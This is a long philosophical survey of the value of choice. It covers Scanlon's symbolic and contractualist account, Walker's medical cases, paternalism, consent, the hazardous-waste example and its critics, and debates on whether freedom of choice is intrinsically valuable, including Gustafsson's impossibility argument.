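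A person can also lose standing without anyone doubting their competence. Being denied the vote can have this effect, even though a single vote hardly ever settles an election and so has little instrumental value for the voter. Judith Shklar's *American Citizenship* (1989) describes speakers in Massachusetts who wanted to abolish the property qualification for voting. They conceded that having the vote made little practical difference, but said that men without property "ardently desired" it because going without it put them in the situation of Virginia's slaves. After the Civil War, according to Shklar, freed slaves saw the vote as the public sign that their servitude was over. Frederick Douglass, an abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, also wanted it for self-protection.

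### Walker's patients

The philosopher Tom Walker applies Scanlon's idea to medicine in *Value of choice* (2020). Medical ethicists usually say that patients should choose their treatment because they are the best judges of their own interests, or because choosing is how they make their lives their own. Walker accepts both reasons but thinks they don't cover every case. A patient who believes her doctor knows better and has her interests at heart has an instrumental reason to let the doctor decide. And choosing between two very similar antibiotics rarely shapes anyone's life. Even so, the patient may want the doctor to ask which one she would like, if only so that she can say she doesn't mind.

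On Walker's account, the symbolic value lies in having the opportunity to choose, even if the patient doesn't take it. If she tells the doctor to decide, the doctor does not belittle her by doing so. The other two kinds of value mostly require the person to make the choice herself. For example, a patient gains nothing from being the best judge of her own interests if someone else decides for her.

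In one of Walker's cases, a patient discusses his treatment with his adult daughter, says he doesn't know what to do, and asks her to choose. She decides against any active intervention. If patients should choose because choosing is a way of governing oneself, it isn't clear that the doctor may follow her decision, since the patient didn't make it. Walker points out that even the patient's decision to delegate may not have been autonomous, because he may never have properly understood the risks and benefits. If the concern is instead with the patient's standing, there is no problem, because the doctor gave him the choice and he did what he liked with it.

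Scanlon's own examples don't fit this account perfectly. The diner has the opportunity to order, and handing the menu to someone else would embarrass him. Scanlon also says that relying on others for such choices can show that a person lacks the status of a competent adult, although it is worse if others don't allow them to choose. The difference probably lies in the surrounding practice. Competent people often ask their doctors to decide, so a patient who does so reveals nothing embarrassing, whereas a diner who asks for help when everyone else at the table orders confidently in French does. Walker is mainly interested in whether the doctor wrongs the patient, and a doctor who decides because the patient asked her to has done nothing wrong, even if the patient's friends think less of him for asking.

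Some of Walker's conclusions are more controversial. Ethicists normally count a choice as autonomous only if the person understands what they are choosing. But Walker thinks doctors must sometimes respect choices that patients make without using the information they have, including choices the doctors believe are bad for them. He argues that people don't have a genuine opportunity to choose if others can overrule the result, so a doctor who acts only on choices she considers correct, or correctly arrived at, has in effect kept the decision for herself.

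This doesn't oblige doctors to do whatever patients ask. A man with a cold may ask for antibiotics, which don't work against the viruses that cause colds. A doctor who says no implies nothing about his competence or importance, because she would say the same to a colleague. Walker makes an exception when other people in the patient's position would get the treatment. If the doctor gives in to lawyers who make a fuss and refuses cleaners who ask politely, she insults the cleaners, even though the drug would do them no good.

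Walker also doesn't require doctors to do or offer anything they believe is harmful. The bad choices they must respect are refusals of treatment that would help, and a doctor can usually respect a refusal just by not giving the treatment. Consent makes permissible something that would otherwise be wrong, and Walker leaves open whether a choice that isn't autonomous can count as consent. So a man who hasn't really understood an operation may be entitled to refuse it, although his agreement might not permit the surgeon to go ahead. This asymmetry seems sensible, given how serious it is to cut someone open.

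### Who has most at stake

Walker thinks doctors need to be especially careful with people who already struggle to be recognised as competent equals. He includes people who face discrimination, such as members of minorities, migrants and people with some mental illnesses. He also includes what he calls transitional groups, such as teenagers trying to gain this recognition and older people with declining abilities trying to keep it.

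A forty-year-old engineer whose consultant forgets to ask which day she would like her scan will put it down to a busy clinic. An eighty-year-old whose doctors have recently started talking to her son instead of her may not be able to explain it that way, because to her and everyone else in the room it is further evidence that people no longer think she can make decisions.

Walker thinks that if patients in general may turn down beneficial treatment, or stay at home when this puts their health at greater risk, older patients with declining capacity should be able to do so too. He also warns that "supported" decisions, which many people favour, can be demeaning. In these, someone helps the patient reach a choice that better reflects what she cares about. If doctors insist on this help for some patients but let others simply choose, the patients who must accept it can tell that the doctors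 doubt their ability to choose alone.

Walker argues from imagined cases and gives no data on how often patients take a doctor's silence in this way, so it is unclear how much standing they lose in practice. The loss probably varies a good deal between clinics.

### If nobody had the choice

Symbolic value depends on what other people get to choose, so it seems that one could remove it by taking the choice away from everybody. Scanlon (2019), in the lecture handout *Health Care and Responsibility*, notes that symbolic reasons depend on social conventions, which vary a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marriage and Domestic Partnership* describes marriage based on individual choice and romantic love as a product of particular times and cultures, and reports that its rise in the West is popularly dated to the eighteenth century. People might think less of a woman whose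 parents arrange her marriage if all her friends find their own husbands, but not where parents have always arranged marriages. A sceptic could say that a value so dependent on local custom is a weak reason to let people choose.

Whether a choice marks a person's standing depends on convention, but someone denied that choice still loses something. Banknotes are worth something only because people accept them, yet a man who loses his wallet still loses money. Likewise, as long as most teenagers choose their own clothes, a boy whose mother chooses his has a reason to mind.

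It is also hard to take a choice away from everybody, because the people who take it away usually keep it themselves. Walker says the standing at stake for patients includes their standing relative to the professionals who treat them. A hospital that let its patients choose nothing would treat them all alike but put them all below the staff.

People also compare themselves with others who live under different rules. Shklar discusses James Otis, a New England pamphleteer who protested in 1764 that the colonies had no voice in the British Parliament. He didn't ask for a wider suffrage, and he seemed content with the English system of the time, in which other men of the same class and locality elected representatives for men without a vote. Parliament shut out all the colonists, so Otis was no worse off than his neighbours, but he felt demeaned because men just like him in England were not shut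 out.

Some customs leave everyone with equal standing, and then the symbolic reason for wanting a choice no longer applies, though other reasons may remain. A woman whose parents choose her husband, in a society where all parents do so, may lose no standing but still end up with a man she can't bear.

More troublingly, the comparison with others leads some people to value a choice precisely because others don't have it. In Shklar's account of Virginia's constitutional convention of 1829–30, white men without the vote repeatedly said they wanted it because it would distinguish them from women and slaves. In New York in 1821, the radicals who had just voted for universal male suffrage took the vote away from the state's free black men. Scanlon's account doesn't support valuing a choice for that reason, because he thinks people have reason to want the status of a competent person, which everyone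 can have at once.

### Feelings and standing

A teenager who doesn't care who picks his clothes seems to lose nothing when his mother does it, while one who hates his school uniform seems to lose a lot. This suggests that the symbolic value of choice is only about sparing people's feelings. If so, a tactful doctor could make all the decisions as long as nobody got upset. The philosophical paper *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect* may seem to support this view. It argues that people are humiliated when their self-respect falls or is actually threatened, and it treats self-respect as psychological. It rejects basing humiliation on the idea of a special dignity that all human beings have.

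That may be right about humiliation. But Scanlon is concerned with whether a person has a certain status "in my own eyes or those of others", and others can come to think less of someone without that person noticing. Suppose a woman with early dementia no longer minds that her doctor directs every question to her son. Her son has got used to answering for her, and the nurse and the next doctor have learned to ask him, so when she does have a view about her treatment, she will have trouble getting anyone to listen.

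The boy who hates his uniform feels humiliated but doesn't have this reason to. Scanlon says the teenagers in his example may *reasonably* feel humiliated, which implies that such feelings can also be unreasonable. He can therefore hold that one thin-skinned person's reaction doesn't settle how much a kind of choice matters. Walker similarly thinks that whether denying a patient a choice is demeaning depends heavily on the social context and isn't settled by the patient's individual characteristics.

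Feelings do matter to some extent. The diner orders partly to avoid embarrassment, which may be why his reason seems weaker than those in the other examples, and why the prospect of a much better dinner could reasonably change his mind.

### When the judgement is true

In Scanlon's restaurant example, the friends would be right, because he imagines that he really does know less than they do. Walker accepts that it is not normally demeaning to treat people as unable to do what they cannot do, and in his conclusion he calls it demeaning to treat patients as less than competent equals where they "are in fact competent". A nurse who stops a delirious man from discharging himself does not insult him, any more than an examiner insults a learner driver by failing her. This may suggest that doctors can avoid the insult simply by assessing people's competence correctly.

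Even a correct judgement can give someone a reason to want the choice. The diner would still rather keep his ignorance to himself, though he would have no grounds for complaint if his friends noticed it. So the truth of the judgement matters more to whether others have wronged him than to whether the choice was valuable to him.

Many judgements of incompetence are also only partly true. Walker stresses that competence is specific to the decision, can vary over time, and depends on how much support a person has. A woman who can no longer manage her investments may still know whether she wants a hip operation. If her family take over all her decisions, they are treating a true belief about her investments as though it covered everything else.

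Even a true judgement can be part of an insult if people apply it selectively. Suppose twenty eighty-year-olds and twenty forty-year-olds refuse an operation, and eight of the older patients and six of the younger ones can't explain its risks. If doctors test only the older patients, they may be right about everyone who fails, but they make older people earn a choice that younger people simply have. Walker objects to this practice of asking people in marginal or transitional groups to demonstrate their understanding when nobody asks others to.

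People sometimes disagree about whether the choice a paternalist law restricts is a bad one. Scanlon thinks this helps explain why people resent such laws, since the people a law labels less than competent may merely value different things from the majority.

If a patient can't make a particular decision even with help, and her doctors hold everyone to the same standard, they don't insult her by making the decision themselves. They can still insult her in how they do it, for instance by discussing her as though she weren't in the room.

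## When the value of choice gives a person a claim on others

People may have good reason to want a choice that nobody owes them, such as a teenager who wants to choose his own jacket or a diner who wants to order his own dinner. Scanlon says in his lectures that the value of choice, as described so far, is "purely personal", and he needs a further step to get from what a person has reason to want to what other people must do.

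### From a reason to a claim

That step comes from contractualism, his general theory of right and wrong. On this theory, an act is right if it is allowed by principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. To test a rule, one asks what each person would have to put up with under it and what others would have to put up with if it were changed. A person's reasons for wanting a choice are among the grounds for rejecting a rule that denies them that choice.

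Scanlon thinks people can probably reject an arrangement that denies them the chance to shape their lives by choosing when others could easily provide that chance. Suppose a firm allots holiday weeks by drawing names from a hat when it could pass round a sign-up sheet. The staff can reasonably reject the draw, because the sheet would get most of them the weeks they want and would be almost no trouble for the firm. They couldn't reasonably reject it if the firm ran a lifeboat and the sheet would leave the boat without a crew every August. Scanlon thinks people can probably also reject an arrangement that holds them to choices they made under extremely bad conditions, if others could have improved those conditions without great burden.

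Scanlon regards the demand to let outcomes depend on people's choices as independent of the demand to promote their welfare, and says the two can often conflict. He thinks the first demand may go unmet even when people get exactly what they want. His example, taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is an addict who cannot resist a drug but is glad to take it. The addict is in certain respects no worse off for having no alternative, but nobody arranged things so that the result depended on his choice. Ben is in much the same position, because he would have bought the insurance anyway. On this account he has some ground for complaint, though the legislators may have a good answer if letting people opt out would be expensive for everyone else.

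### Whose valuation counts

People value the same choice differently, so a rule that one person finds intolerable may not bother another. Scanlon's "fully individualized value" reflects these differences because it is worked out for one particular person. But someone drafting a law or a moral principle doesn't know these values for everyone it will affect. Scanlon therefore thinks moral argument uses "normalized value", a rough assignment of values to whole categories of choice that people treat as a fair starting point. For example, we take it for granted that choosing what we wear and whom we live with is very important, and that choosing what other people wear is much less important, although some people would disagree.

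For a driver who hates seat belts and always leaves his undone, the fully individualized value of the freedom not to wear one depends on how much he minds the belt, how much he minds being told to wear it, how bad a crash would be for him, and how sensibly he decides when he gets into the car. That value may be lower than he thinks, because he may overestimate how sensibly he decides. The normalized value is what drivers in general, with ordinary foresight and self-control, have reason to place on this freedom. Scanlon thinks it is low, so this driver could not reject a seat-belt law just by showing that he feels unusually strongly about it.

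Scanlon argues that letting each person decide is only a partial solution to the problem of fairness, because people differ in how much they value having a choice, and in how much they value being able to choose whether to have it. For example, a driver who knows he is careless may prefer a car that gives him persistent warnings.

Normalized values may disadvantage people with minority tastes, since the "normal" valuation could be just the majority's. Scanlon calls justifying such standards a difficult problem in moral theory and doesn't try to solve it in the lectures. This leaves a gap in the argument, because whether a person's claim succeeds can depend on how the standard treats people like them.

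### Restricting people for their own good

Scanlon thinks that a law restricting people's freedom for their own good is likely to seem justified where:

1. people who make a certain choice are likely to suffer a very serious loss;
2. the circumstances in which they choose make having the choice a poor protection against that loss;
3. they would lose very little opportunity to express themselves;
4. the tendency to choose wrongly is widespread, so the law insults no particular group.

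Seat-belt laws meet the criteria on this list well. The loss they guard against is death or serious injury, which is unlikely for any one driver but will happen to some of the many who drive unbelted. Drivers decide whether to wear a belt as they set off, when they are thinking about where they are going, and after many safe journeys they come to believe it is unnecessary. Hardly anyone expresses much by not wearing a belt, and nearly everyone might forget to put one on. The drivers who object most to these laws will probably dispute the point about expression, since they see refusing the belt as a way to show that they run their own lives.

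Laws on wages and hours are more contested. Scanlon notes that people sometimes call them paternalistic, but he thinks the resentment that paternalism provokes need not extend to them. A law might limit the working week to 48 hours, for example, because very long hours can ruin a person's health. Being free to refuse those hours may protect workers poorly even if they judge their interests well. If an employer can easily replace anyone who refuses a 70-hour week, a worker may sensibly accept it to avoid unemployment. A legislator can therefore support the limit without thinking that workers choose badly, and in that case the limit doesn't brand them as incompetent.

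The limit still takes away a choice that some people have reason to value. A young couple saving for a house may want the extra hours, and a self-employed carpenter may love his work and have no employer he needs protection from. If the law stops the carpenter from working longer purely for the sake of his health, he has a much stronger complaint than the factory worker. Scanlon says that whether people have reason to resent the law depends on the reasons for it and on their actual reasons for wanting the freedom they would lose.

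### Consent and the "Agree" button

Scanlon also uses the value of choice to explain why people who had a choice sometimes can't complain about the result. In the 2013 article, he imagines someone rushing to meet a deadline when their computer requires them to install an update. They click "Agree" without reading the terms, and later wonder whether they have assigned half their income for life, and their whole estate, to Bill Gates.

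On what Scanlon calls the will-based view, each person has a basic moral power to make an outcome legitimate by consenting to it or voluntarily giving up a right. Nothing deeper explains this power. The choice must express the person's will, so it doesn't count if they were coerced or didn't know what they were agreeing to. On this view the computer user seems safe, since they never intended to give Gates anything.

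The will-based view seems to work well for a climber who signs a form saying that he understands the risks and won't hold the gym liable for injuries on its wall, unless the gym was negligent. It works badly for a man whose gym is closing down. The owners write to tell him that they will give away anything left in the lockers after 1 April. He means to fetch his shoes and tennis racquet, forgets, and loses them. Scanlon thinks the owners are justified, and that notifying him is a crucial part of what justifies them. But although the man had a choice, he never decided to give up his things, so an act of will can't be what justifies the owners.

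Scanlon then supposes that the climber signed the form without reading it because he was trying to impress the woman he was talking to, although the manager had tried to draw his attention to it. Scanlon thinks the waiver can still be valid, because the climber should reasonably have understood what he was signing. The person at the computer is not bound, because nobody should reasonably expect a software update to cost them half their income. This is a different reason from the one the will-based view gives.

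A defender of the will-based view could say that the locker case isn't about consent. The owners can't store people's shoes forever, and this may be enough to justify emptying the lockers after fair notice. Consent could still have a power of its own in cases such as marriage, which seem to require a conscious decision. Scanlon accepts that marriage may require one, but thinks the value of choice explains why. When the stakes are very high, people need protection from being bound by accident. When the stakes are lower, other people's need to rely on an agreement, or to empty the lockers, limits how much they must do to check that someone really meant to consent. Since the value of choice already explains why the requirement varies, he sees no need for a separate moral power.

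### The hazardous waste

Scanlon's main test case is a town that must remove hazardous waste. He describes it most fully in the 1986 lectures and returns to it in *What We Owe to Each Other*. The waste lies in an illegal dump near people's homes and will eventually seep into the water supply. Moving it will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of particularly sensitive people who go near it. The officials find a remote site, put up fences and signs, wet the material down, cover the trucks, and warn everyone to stay indoors.

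Some people come to harm anyway. One man never hears the warnings and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears them but doesn't take them seriously, so she sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence to see how the work is done. Scanlon stipulates that the officials did all they could reasonably be expected to do for both of them, so neither can complain. But the reasons seem to differ. The man can't complain because reaching him would have been too great a burden, whereas the woman seems to have only herself to blame.

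On the forfeiture view, a person who knowingly passes up the chance to avoid a harm gives up the right to complain of it. This fits the case of the woman who climbed the fence. Scanlon shows that the view isn't about what foolish people deserve by adding a third person, who knows the danger but goes outside because the weather is perfect for a project she cares about. Given her age and health, she decides the project is worth the risk. Her decision is sensible, but she is just as responsible for what happens to her as the woman who climbed the fence.

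The choice to go near the waste has no attraction in itself, since people would rather there were no waste. The case is awkward for Scanlon because the warnings seem to be just one more safety measure, like the fences. He replies that people want such risks to be under their own control as far as possible. The officials failed to give the walker this control, but the woman had it, even though it turned out to be worth less to her than it would be to most people. Scanlon also describes a man who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. This man never decides to take a risk, but Scanlon thinks he can't complain either, if the officials did enough to warn and protect him.

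On Scanlon's account, a person's claim therefore depends on whether others did enough for them by putting them in the position from which they chose. He thinks the forfeiture view gives too little weight to how good that position was. People know that they sometimes choose the worse option, even when they know it is worse, so they can reasonably want some protection against their own mistakes.

He accepts that people can forfeit rights. Someone who commits a crime gives up the right not to suffer the legal penalty, provided that the law is justified. But the forfeiture follows from the law's justification and can't be part of it. In the case of the woman at the waste site, no rule attaches a penalty to climbing the fence. She has already received all the protection she was entitled to, but she keeps her right to treatment or rescue unless some justified policy makes her forfeit it. A hospital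 can't turn her away merely because she caused her own injury.

### Was enough done for the curious woman?

Voorhoeve turns the case into a choice between policies. He calls the woman Curious and the man Walker, and assumes the officials know there will be one person like each of them, but not who. The officials can pay for either a standard warning that reaches everyone or a more vivid one that persuades everyone it reaches but doesn't reach Walker. He later replaces the vivid warning with a third policy, doing the work under a cover that makes the fumes much less harmful.

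| Policy | Curious | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warning to everyone | Hears it, goes to look, suffers permanent lung damage | Hears it and stays healthy |
| Vivid warning to most people | Hears it and stays healthy | Never hears it, suffers permanent lung damage |
| Covered site, warning to most people | Hears it, stays in because there is nothing to see | Never hears it, has a cough for a week |

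Most people would probably choose the standard warning over the vivid one, because Curious could have avoided the harm and Walker could not. Voorhoeve thinks Scanlon can't explain this, because the warning did nothing to keep Curious safe. Scanlon's defence is that such a warning protects most people, and it rests partly on the cost and uncertainty of tracking everyone's peculiarities. But the officials in this example already know how the population will respond. Governments use the same sort of information when they put pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets, so the cost of gathering it doesn't justify ignoring it.

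The forfeiture view explains the preference for the standard warning, but it also implies that the officials should choose the standard warning over the covered site, since Curious couldn't complain about her ruined lungs and Walker could complain about his cough. This seems absurd, and Voorhoeve rejects the view because it ignores how bad it is for Curious to be strongly tempted to do something disastrous.

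Voorhoeve proposes judging the situation of people who can make a free and informed choice by the "potential value" of their opportunities, which depends on what they could achieve and how disposed they are to choose well. For people who couldn't reasonably be expected to choose differently, like Walker when he hasn't heard the warning, he looks only at how they end up. With the standard warning, Curious at least has a way of staying healthy, which puts her in a better position than an uninformed Walker who is certain to be badly hurt. But her temptation makes that opportunity much less valuable, and Voorhoeve judges that sparing her the danger justifies Walker's cough. His view handles both comparisons better than its rivals do. It doesn't settle how much worse than a cough Walker's illness would have to be before the officials should choose the standard warning, so Voorhoeve relies on his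 own judgement there.

Scanlon later defended his verdict on Curious with an analogy to vaccination, developed from the work of Johann Frick. As Stemplowska describes it in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, one scheme gives everyone a vaccine that works for 95% of people, though nobody can know beforehand which ones. Another gives a fully effective vaccine to 95% of people, chosen at random, and a placebo to the rest. Scanlon thinks the first scheme protects everyone, including those who later fall ill, but the second does nothing for the people who get the placebo. He thinks the warning is like the first scheme, so the officials can say they protected Curious even though the warning didn't work.

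Stemplowska gives three reasons for rejecting this. First, we often know in advance who will ignore a warning, as with the friend who will certainly text while driving, and then the warning is more like a vaccine given to people it is known not to help. Second, Curious was harmed *because* of the warning, as if by a vaccine that prevents the disease but has a side effect that kills 5% of those who take it. It would be strange to say that those 5% had been protected. Third, each person starts with a 95% chance of avoiding harm under both of Scanlon's schemes, so it is hard to see why only one of them protects everybody.

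Her objection that the warning caused the harm seems especially damaging to the claim that Curious was protected. It doesn't follow that Curious has a complaint, since, as Stemplowska points out, people can lack a complaint even without an adequate chance to avoid a harm, if protecting them would have burdened others too much. Perhaps this is the only justification the officials can give Curious. But they give the same one to the walker who never heard the warning, and Scanlon wanted to explain why the two cases seem different.

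### Whether the two views come apart

In *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Serena Olsaretti (2013) doubts that Scanlon's view is a rival to the forfeiture view. She argues that the most distinctive version of his account is at best incomplete, because it can justify holding people responsible for only a restricted class of burdens. Scanlon could extend it to cover more burdens, but she thinks it would then no longer be clear how it differed from a plausible version of the forfeiture view.

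Whether the man who forgot the warning is a counterexample to the forfeiture view depends on how one states that view. Olsaretti describes it as the view that people may be required to bear certain burdens if *and only if* they actively chose them. The man is then a counterexample, assuming Scanlon is right that he can't complain. Voorhoeve takes it to be only the claim that an informed choice is enough to remove a complaint. Negligence could then remove one too, so the man is not a counterexample. A forfeiture theorist who also insisted on good conditions for choosing would agree with Scanlon about most cases.

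In *Reply to Serena Olsaretti*, Scanlon (2013) responds by examining how his account is supposed to explain the role of choice in justifying moral principles, institutions and policies. The lectures locate the disagreement in this justifying role. Both sides accept that a person's choice can settle what they are owed once a justified rule is in place. They disagree about whether, when we are deciding on the rule, a harm counts for less merely because its victims will have chosen to risk it. Scanlon's opponent thinks it does, while Scanlon first asks how much the chance to avoid the harm was worth. The two could agree about every case in this section and still disagree about how much protection to build into a new pension scheme.

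### Rawls and Nozick

The question of whether people had a good enough choice also arises for whole economies. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objects to an unregulated market because it lets people's incomes depend too much on talent and family circumstances, which are "arbitrary from a moral point of view". Even the willingness to make an effort depends on upbringing, so we can't dismiss poor people's complaints by saying they could have tried harder. Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that Rawls's argument attributes everything noteworthy about a person to outside causes, and so belittles the autonomy that his own theory depends on.

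Scanlon thinks Nozick would be right if Rawls's point were simply that effort has causes. Every choice may have causes, including those people make in a society Rawls would consider just. Suppose a society without large inequalities needs some people to work overtime and offers a bonus big enough to attract volunteers. Those who prefer money to leisure take it and end up richer. Their preferences have causes too, but those who decline have no complaint, because offering them that choice in those circumstances was as much as anyone could reasonably ask.

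An unregulated market gives no such assurance. Earlier voluntary transactions determine the conditions people start from, which could be almost anything. Scanlon imagines that he works hard and becomes wealthy, while someone who suffers the psychological effects of a bad start doesn't try, and stays poor. Scanlon can take pride in his perseverance, which really is his. But it doesn't follow that he should have more money, because giving the other person a choice under those conditions was not doing enough for them.

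Scanlon doesn't claim that Rawls meant this, and he admits that it may seem only to restate the dispute. Nozick, following John Locke, thinks we have done enough for a person if nobody has violated their natural rights, while Rawls thinks we must meet principles that people would accept without knowing their own place in society. Scanlon still finds the restatement useful because it takes causation out of the argument and lets opponents of Nozick say that they value liberty too. That seems right, although the restatement gives someone who already agrees with Nozick about rights no reason to change their mind.

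### Responsibility for one's own illness

In a 2019 lecture on health care, Scanlon considers the economist Julian Le Grand's view that risky behaviour can affect people's eligibility for state-funded treatment. He finds the view harsh but somewhat plausible. He objects, however, that if people lost their claim to care whenever they could have avoided an injury, even pedestrians hit by cars would lose it, because they could have avoided walking near traffic. He argues that we should instead ask which activities people ought to be able to engage in without losing their claim, and that this depends on how strong their reasons are for doing them.

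Scanlon is more sympathetic to letting people's choices affect who gets treated when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. To use invented figures, suppose that 100 people need a kidney each year and only 60 kidneys are available. A lottery gives everyone a 60% chance. Now suppose that 30 of the 100 damaged their kidneys by behaviour they could have avoided, and the authorities announce that such people will go to the back of the queue. If this deters 20 of them, only 80 people need a kidney, and the 70 who did nothing to cause their illness have about an 86% chance. He prefers this policy to a lottery because it reduces demand and gives people a way to improve their chances. Anyone who damaged their kidneys before the announcement never had that choice, so it would be unfair to apply the policy to them.

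The remaining ten people now get nothing, whereas the lottery would have given them a 60% chance. Some of them may be like Curious, in that the announcement was never likely to change what they did. Chau (2024), in *Commentary on "Responsibility for Health and the Value of Choice"*, asks whether Scanlon's account fits our judgements about health care better than luck egalitarianism, which is roughly the view that it is unfair for people to be worse off through bad luck, but not through their own choices. Chau considers the objections to the waste case and is not convinced by Scanlon's defence, which seems to him to rest on a moral difference between natural risks and risks that a policy introduces. He finds this difference hard to grasp and would like Scanlon to defend it in more detail.

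They also differ over "libertarian paternalism", the proposal by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein that institutions should nudge people towards good choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. For example, an employer might enrol employees in a pension unless they opt out. Scanlon points out that unseen influences are always present, but thinks nudges are harder to defend where there is no definitely correct answer and people strongly disagree. Chau thinks such disagreement is not significant, even when it is reasonable, and notes that several political philosophers let the state promote good ways of life while still giving autonomy an important place.

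## Whether freedom of choice is good in itself

Scanlon's reasons for wanting a choice all depend on something besides the choice itself: how well the person chooses, what the result expresses, or how others see someone who wasn't allowed to choose. Many liberals think freedom of choice is also good in itself. On this view, Anna is better off than Ben simply because she could have skipped the insurance.

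In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin argued that freedom is "an end in itself" because people cannot avoid choosing between conflicting aims. He believed that some aims would conflict however well we arranged society, so freedom is not just a temporary need until someone works out the right way to live.

Joseph Raz makes a similar point about particular choices. If a woman can take a well-paid job abroad or a badly paid one near her parents, each job offers a kind of good that the other lacks, and she could reasonably take either. Raz thinks being able to choose in such cases is intrinsically valuable, provided the options are good enough. He connects this with autonomy. Colburn notes that Raz describes autonomy as an ideal of self-creation in which a person is part author of her own life.

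Sen also values freedom for its own sake, and Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, extends the idea beyond human beings. He argues that liberty simply is the opportunity to determine the course of one's life, so it is not a means to some further good. He imagines a horse called Florence whose ranger plans every minute of her day so that she always gets what she wants. Wilcox thinks the ranger harms her. But part of the harm seems to be that she never finds out which meadow she would most like to run in. A sceptic about the intrinsic value of choice can agree that this is a loss, because finding out would have been an outcome of choosing.

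### Saying no nine times

Thomas Hurka tries to isolate the value of choice itself. He starts from the ideal of agency, which consists in having a causal impact on the world and determining facts about it. Suppose one man can take any of ten jobs and becomes a carpenter, while his cousin can only become a carpenter. The first man has also made it the case that he isn't a baker, a clerk or any of the other things he could have been. His cousin isn't a baker either, but had nothing to do with that. Hurka says that someone with ten options can "say no nine times" and is responsible for having said it.

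If agency is good in itself, it may sometimes be worth having a choice even when the result is worse. Gerald Dworkin thought this implication discredited the idea, because it means that someone could prefer a to b and b to c, yet be better off choosing between b and c than getting a. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote, 2021) finds Hurka's defence of the implication persuasive, because living a life of one's own making is worth not always getting what one wants. Whether the implication is absurd surely depends on how much better a is. Many people would rather choose between two decent flats than have the council assign them a slightly nicer one, but few would turn down a mansion to choose between two damp flats. Hurka's defence needs only cases like the first, where the result is slightly worse.

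### Five conditions that conflict

Gustafsson argues that nothing could have the value that liberals attribute to freedom of choice. He sets out five conditions that he thinks must hold if freedom of choice is intrinsically valuable, and proves that they contradict one another in certain cases. All five concern how good the freedom of choice in an option set is, not how well off the person is overall.

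- The Value of Rational Diversity: if a rational person could prefer either of two options to the other, having both offers better freedom of choice than having only one.
- The Insignificance of Dominated Options: adding options that any rational person would rank below one already available doesn't improve the freedom of choice. Sen's example is a second car much like the one on offer but with a defective gearbox.
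- The Harmlessness of Expansions: adding options while keeping all the old ones never makes the freedom of choice worse.
- The Parity of No-Choice Situations: no set with a single option offers better freedom of choice than any other single-option set, since neither offers any.
- The Transitivity of Weakly Better Freedom of Choice: if X offers at least as good freedom of choice as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X offers at least as good as Z. "At least as tall as" works the same way.

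Gustafsson also assumes that a certain kind of case exists. There must be two options that rational people could rank either way, and a third that every rational person prefers to both. The economist Robert Sugden gives the example of three versions of a dental operation: one is painful, one has side effects, and one has neither drawback. In Gustafsson's own example, a person may be able to buy insurance, skip it, or get it free. Buying costs money and skipping is risky, but the free policy has neither drawback. The proof then goes as follows:

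1. {buy, skip, free} offers at least as good freedom of choice as {free}, because adding options does no harm.
2. {buy, skip, free} doesn't offer better freedom of choice than {free}, because every rational person ranks buying and skipping below the free policy.
3. So {free} and {buy, skip, free} offer equally good freedom of choice.
4. {buy, skip, free} offers at least as good freedom of choice as {buy, skip}, again because adding options does no harm.
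5. {buy, skip} offers better freedom of choice than {buy}, because a rational person could prefer either option.
6. So {free} offers better freedom of choice than {buy}. It is as good as {buy, skip, free}, which is at least as good as {buy, skip}, which is better than {buy}.
7. But {free} can't offer better freedom of choice than {buy}, because each contains only one option.

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so if cases like this exist, at least one of the conditions is false. Gustafsson rejects Rational Diversity because it is the only condition that requires some sets to offer better freedom of choice than others. The other four would all be true if no set offered any intrinsically valuable freedom of choice. Without Rational Diversity, Anna's choice is no better in itself than Ben's lack of one.

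Sugden asked how anyone could have reliable intuitions about a value that, if the argument works, doesn't exist. Gustafsson answers that atheists who argue from the existence of evil can likewise say what a wholly good and all-powerful God would do, even though they don't believe in God. This seems a fair reply, so anyone who wants to keep the liberal claim has to reject another condition.

Transitivity and Parity are probably the hardest premises to reject. Economists have suggested that the weight of each of an option's features may vary with social norms and the person's values, which might make the ranking intransitive. Gustafsson points out that the proof can keep the person and the society the same throughout. Sen's example of the man with *Cymbeline* looks like a counterexample to Parity only if one counts the wider freedom to live as one would choose.

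### Options no one should take

Hurka rejects the Insignificance of Dominated Options, because a person who turns down a bad option is responsible for turning it down. Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss lets her keep her salary or take any lower one, without pressuring her to accept less. She can now turn down many salaries, but it is hard to believe that this gives her anything good in itself.

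Hurka discusses the objection that trivial options, which don't affect the goals that structure a person's days or years, seem to add no valuable agency. That objection doesn't apply to Gustafsson's example, since a large pay cut would change the employee's life. Some people have reason to accept less, such as a manager who shares her staff's losses in a bad year, but the lower salary then offers her something the higher one doesn't, so it isn't a dominated option. Gustafsson's example works only if nothing counts in favor of less pay.

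Gustafsson also has a more general argument, which gets from {free} to {buy, skip, free} in two steps. Suppose the insurer adds two more free policies that differ from the original only in ways no rational person would care about, such as the policy number. He thinks this doesn't improve the person's freedom of choice. Then suppose one of the extra policies starts to cost money and the other stops paying out, which makes them equivalent to buying and skipping. There are still three options, and two of them have got worse, so he thinks freedom of choice can't have improved here either.

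Cote rejects both steps. After the first step, the person is responsible for a tiny difference in how their life goes, which has very little value. After the second, their life could go very differently depending on what they choose, so they are responsible for much more. This is true even if only one option is sensible, because people often choose irrationally and are responsible for it, and someone who avoids such mistakes may take pride in that.

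His case is stronger on the second step, because that step makes the options less alike. Three nearly identical policies leave a person with almost nothing to decide. Gustafsson answers that variety counts only when it adds a new desirable feature, and the free policy is already both safe and free of charge. But Gustafsson ignores undesirable features because otherwise the employee's pay cuts would count as valuable variety. So the two-step argument gives anyone not already convinced by the employee's case little extra reason to accept the condition.

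One could also follow David Hume and deny that reason requires anyone to prefer one thing to another. Cote calls this the prevailing view in economics and philosophy. On this view, no option is dominated in the relevant sense, so the case that the proof needs doesn't exist. Gustafsson replies that a Humean defender of choice can't explain why the car with the defective gearbox adds nothing of value. Hurka, however, could accept that the car does add something.

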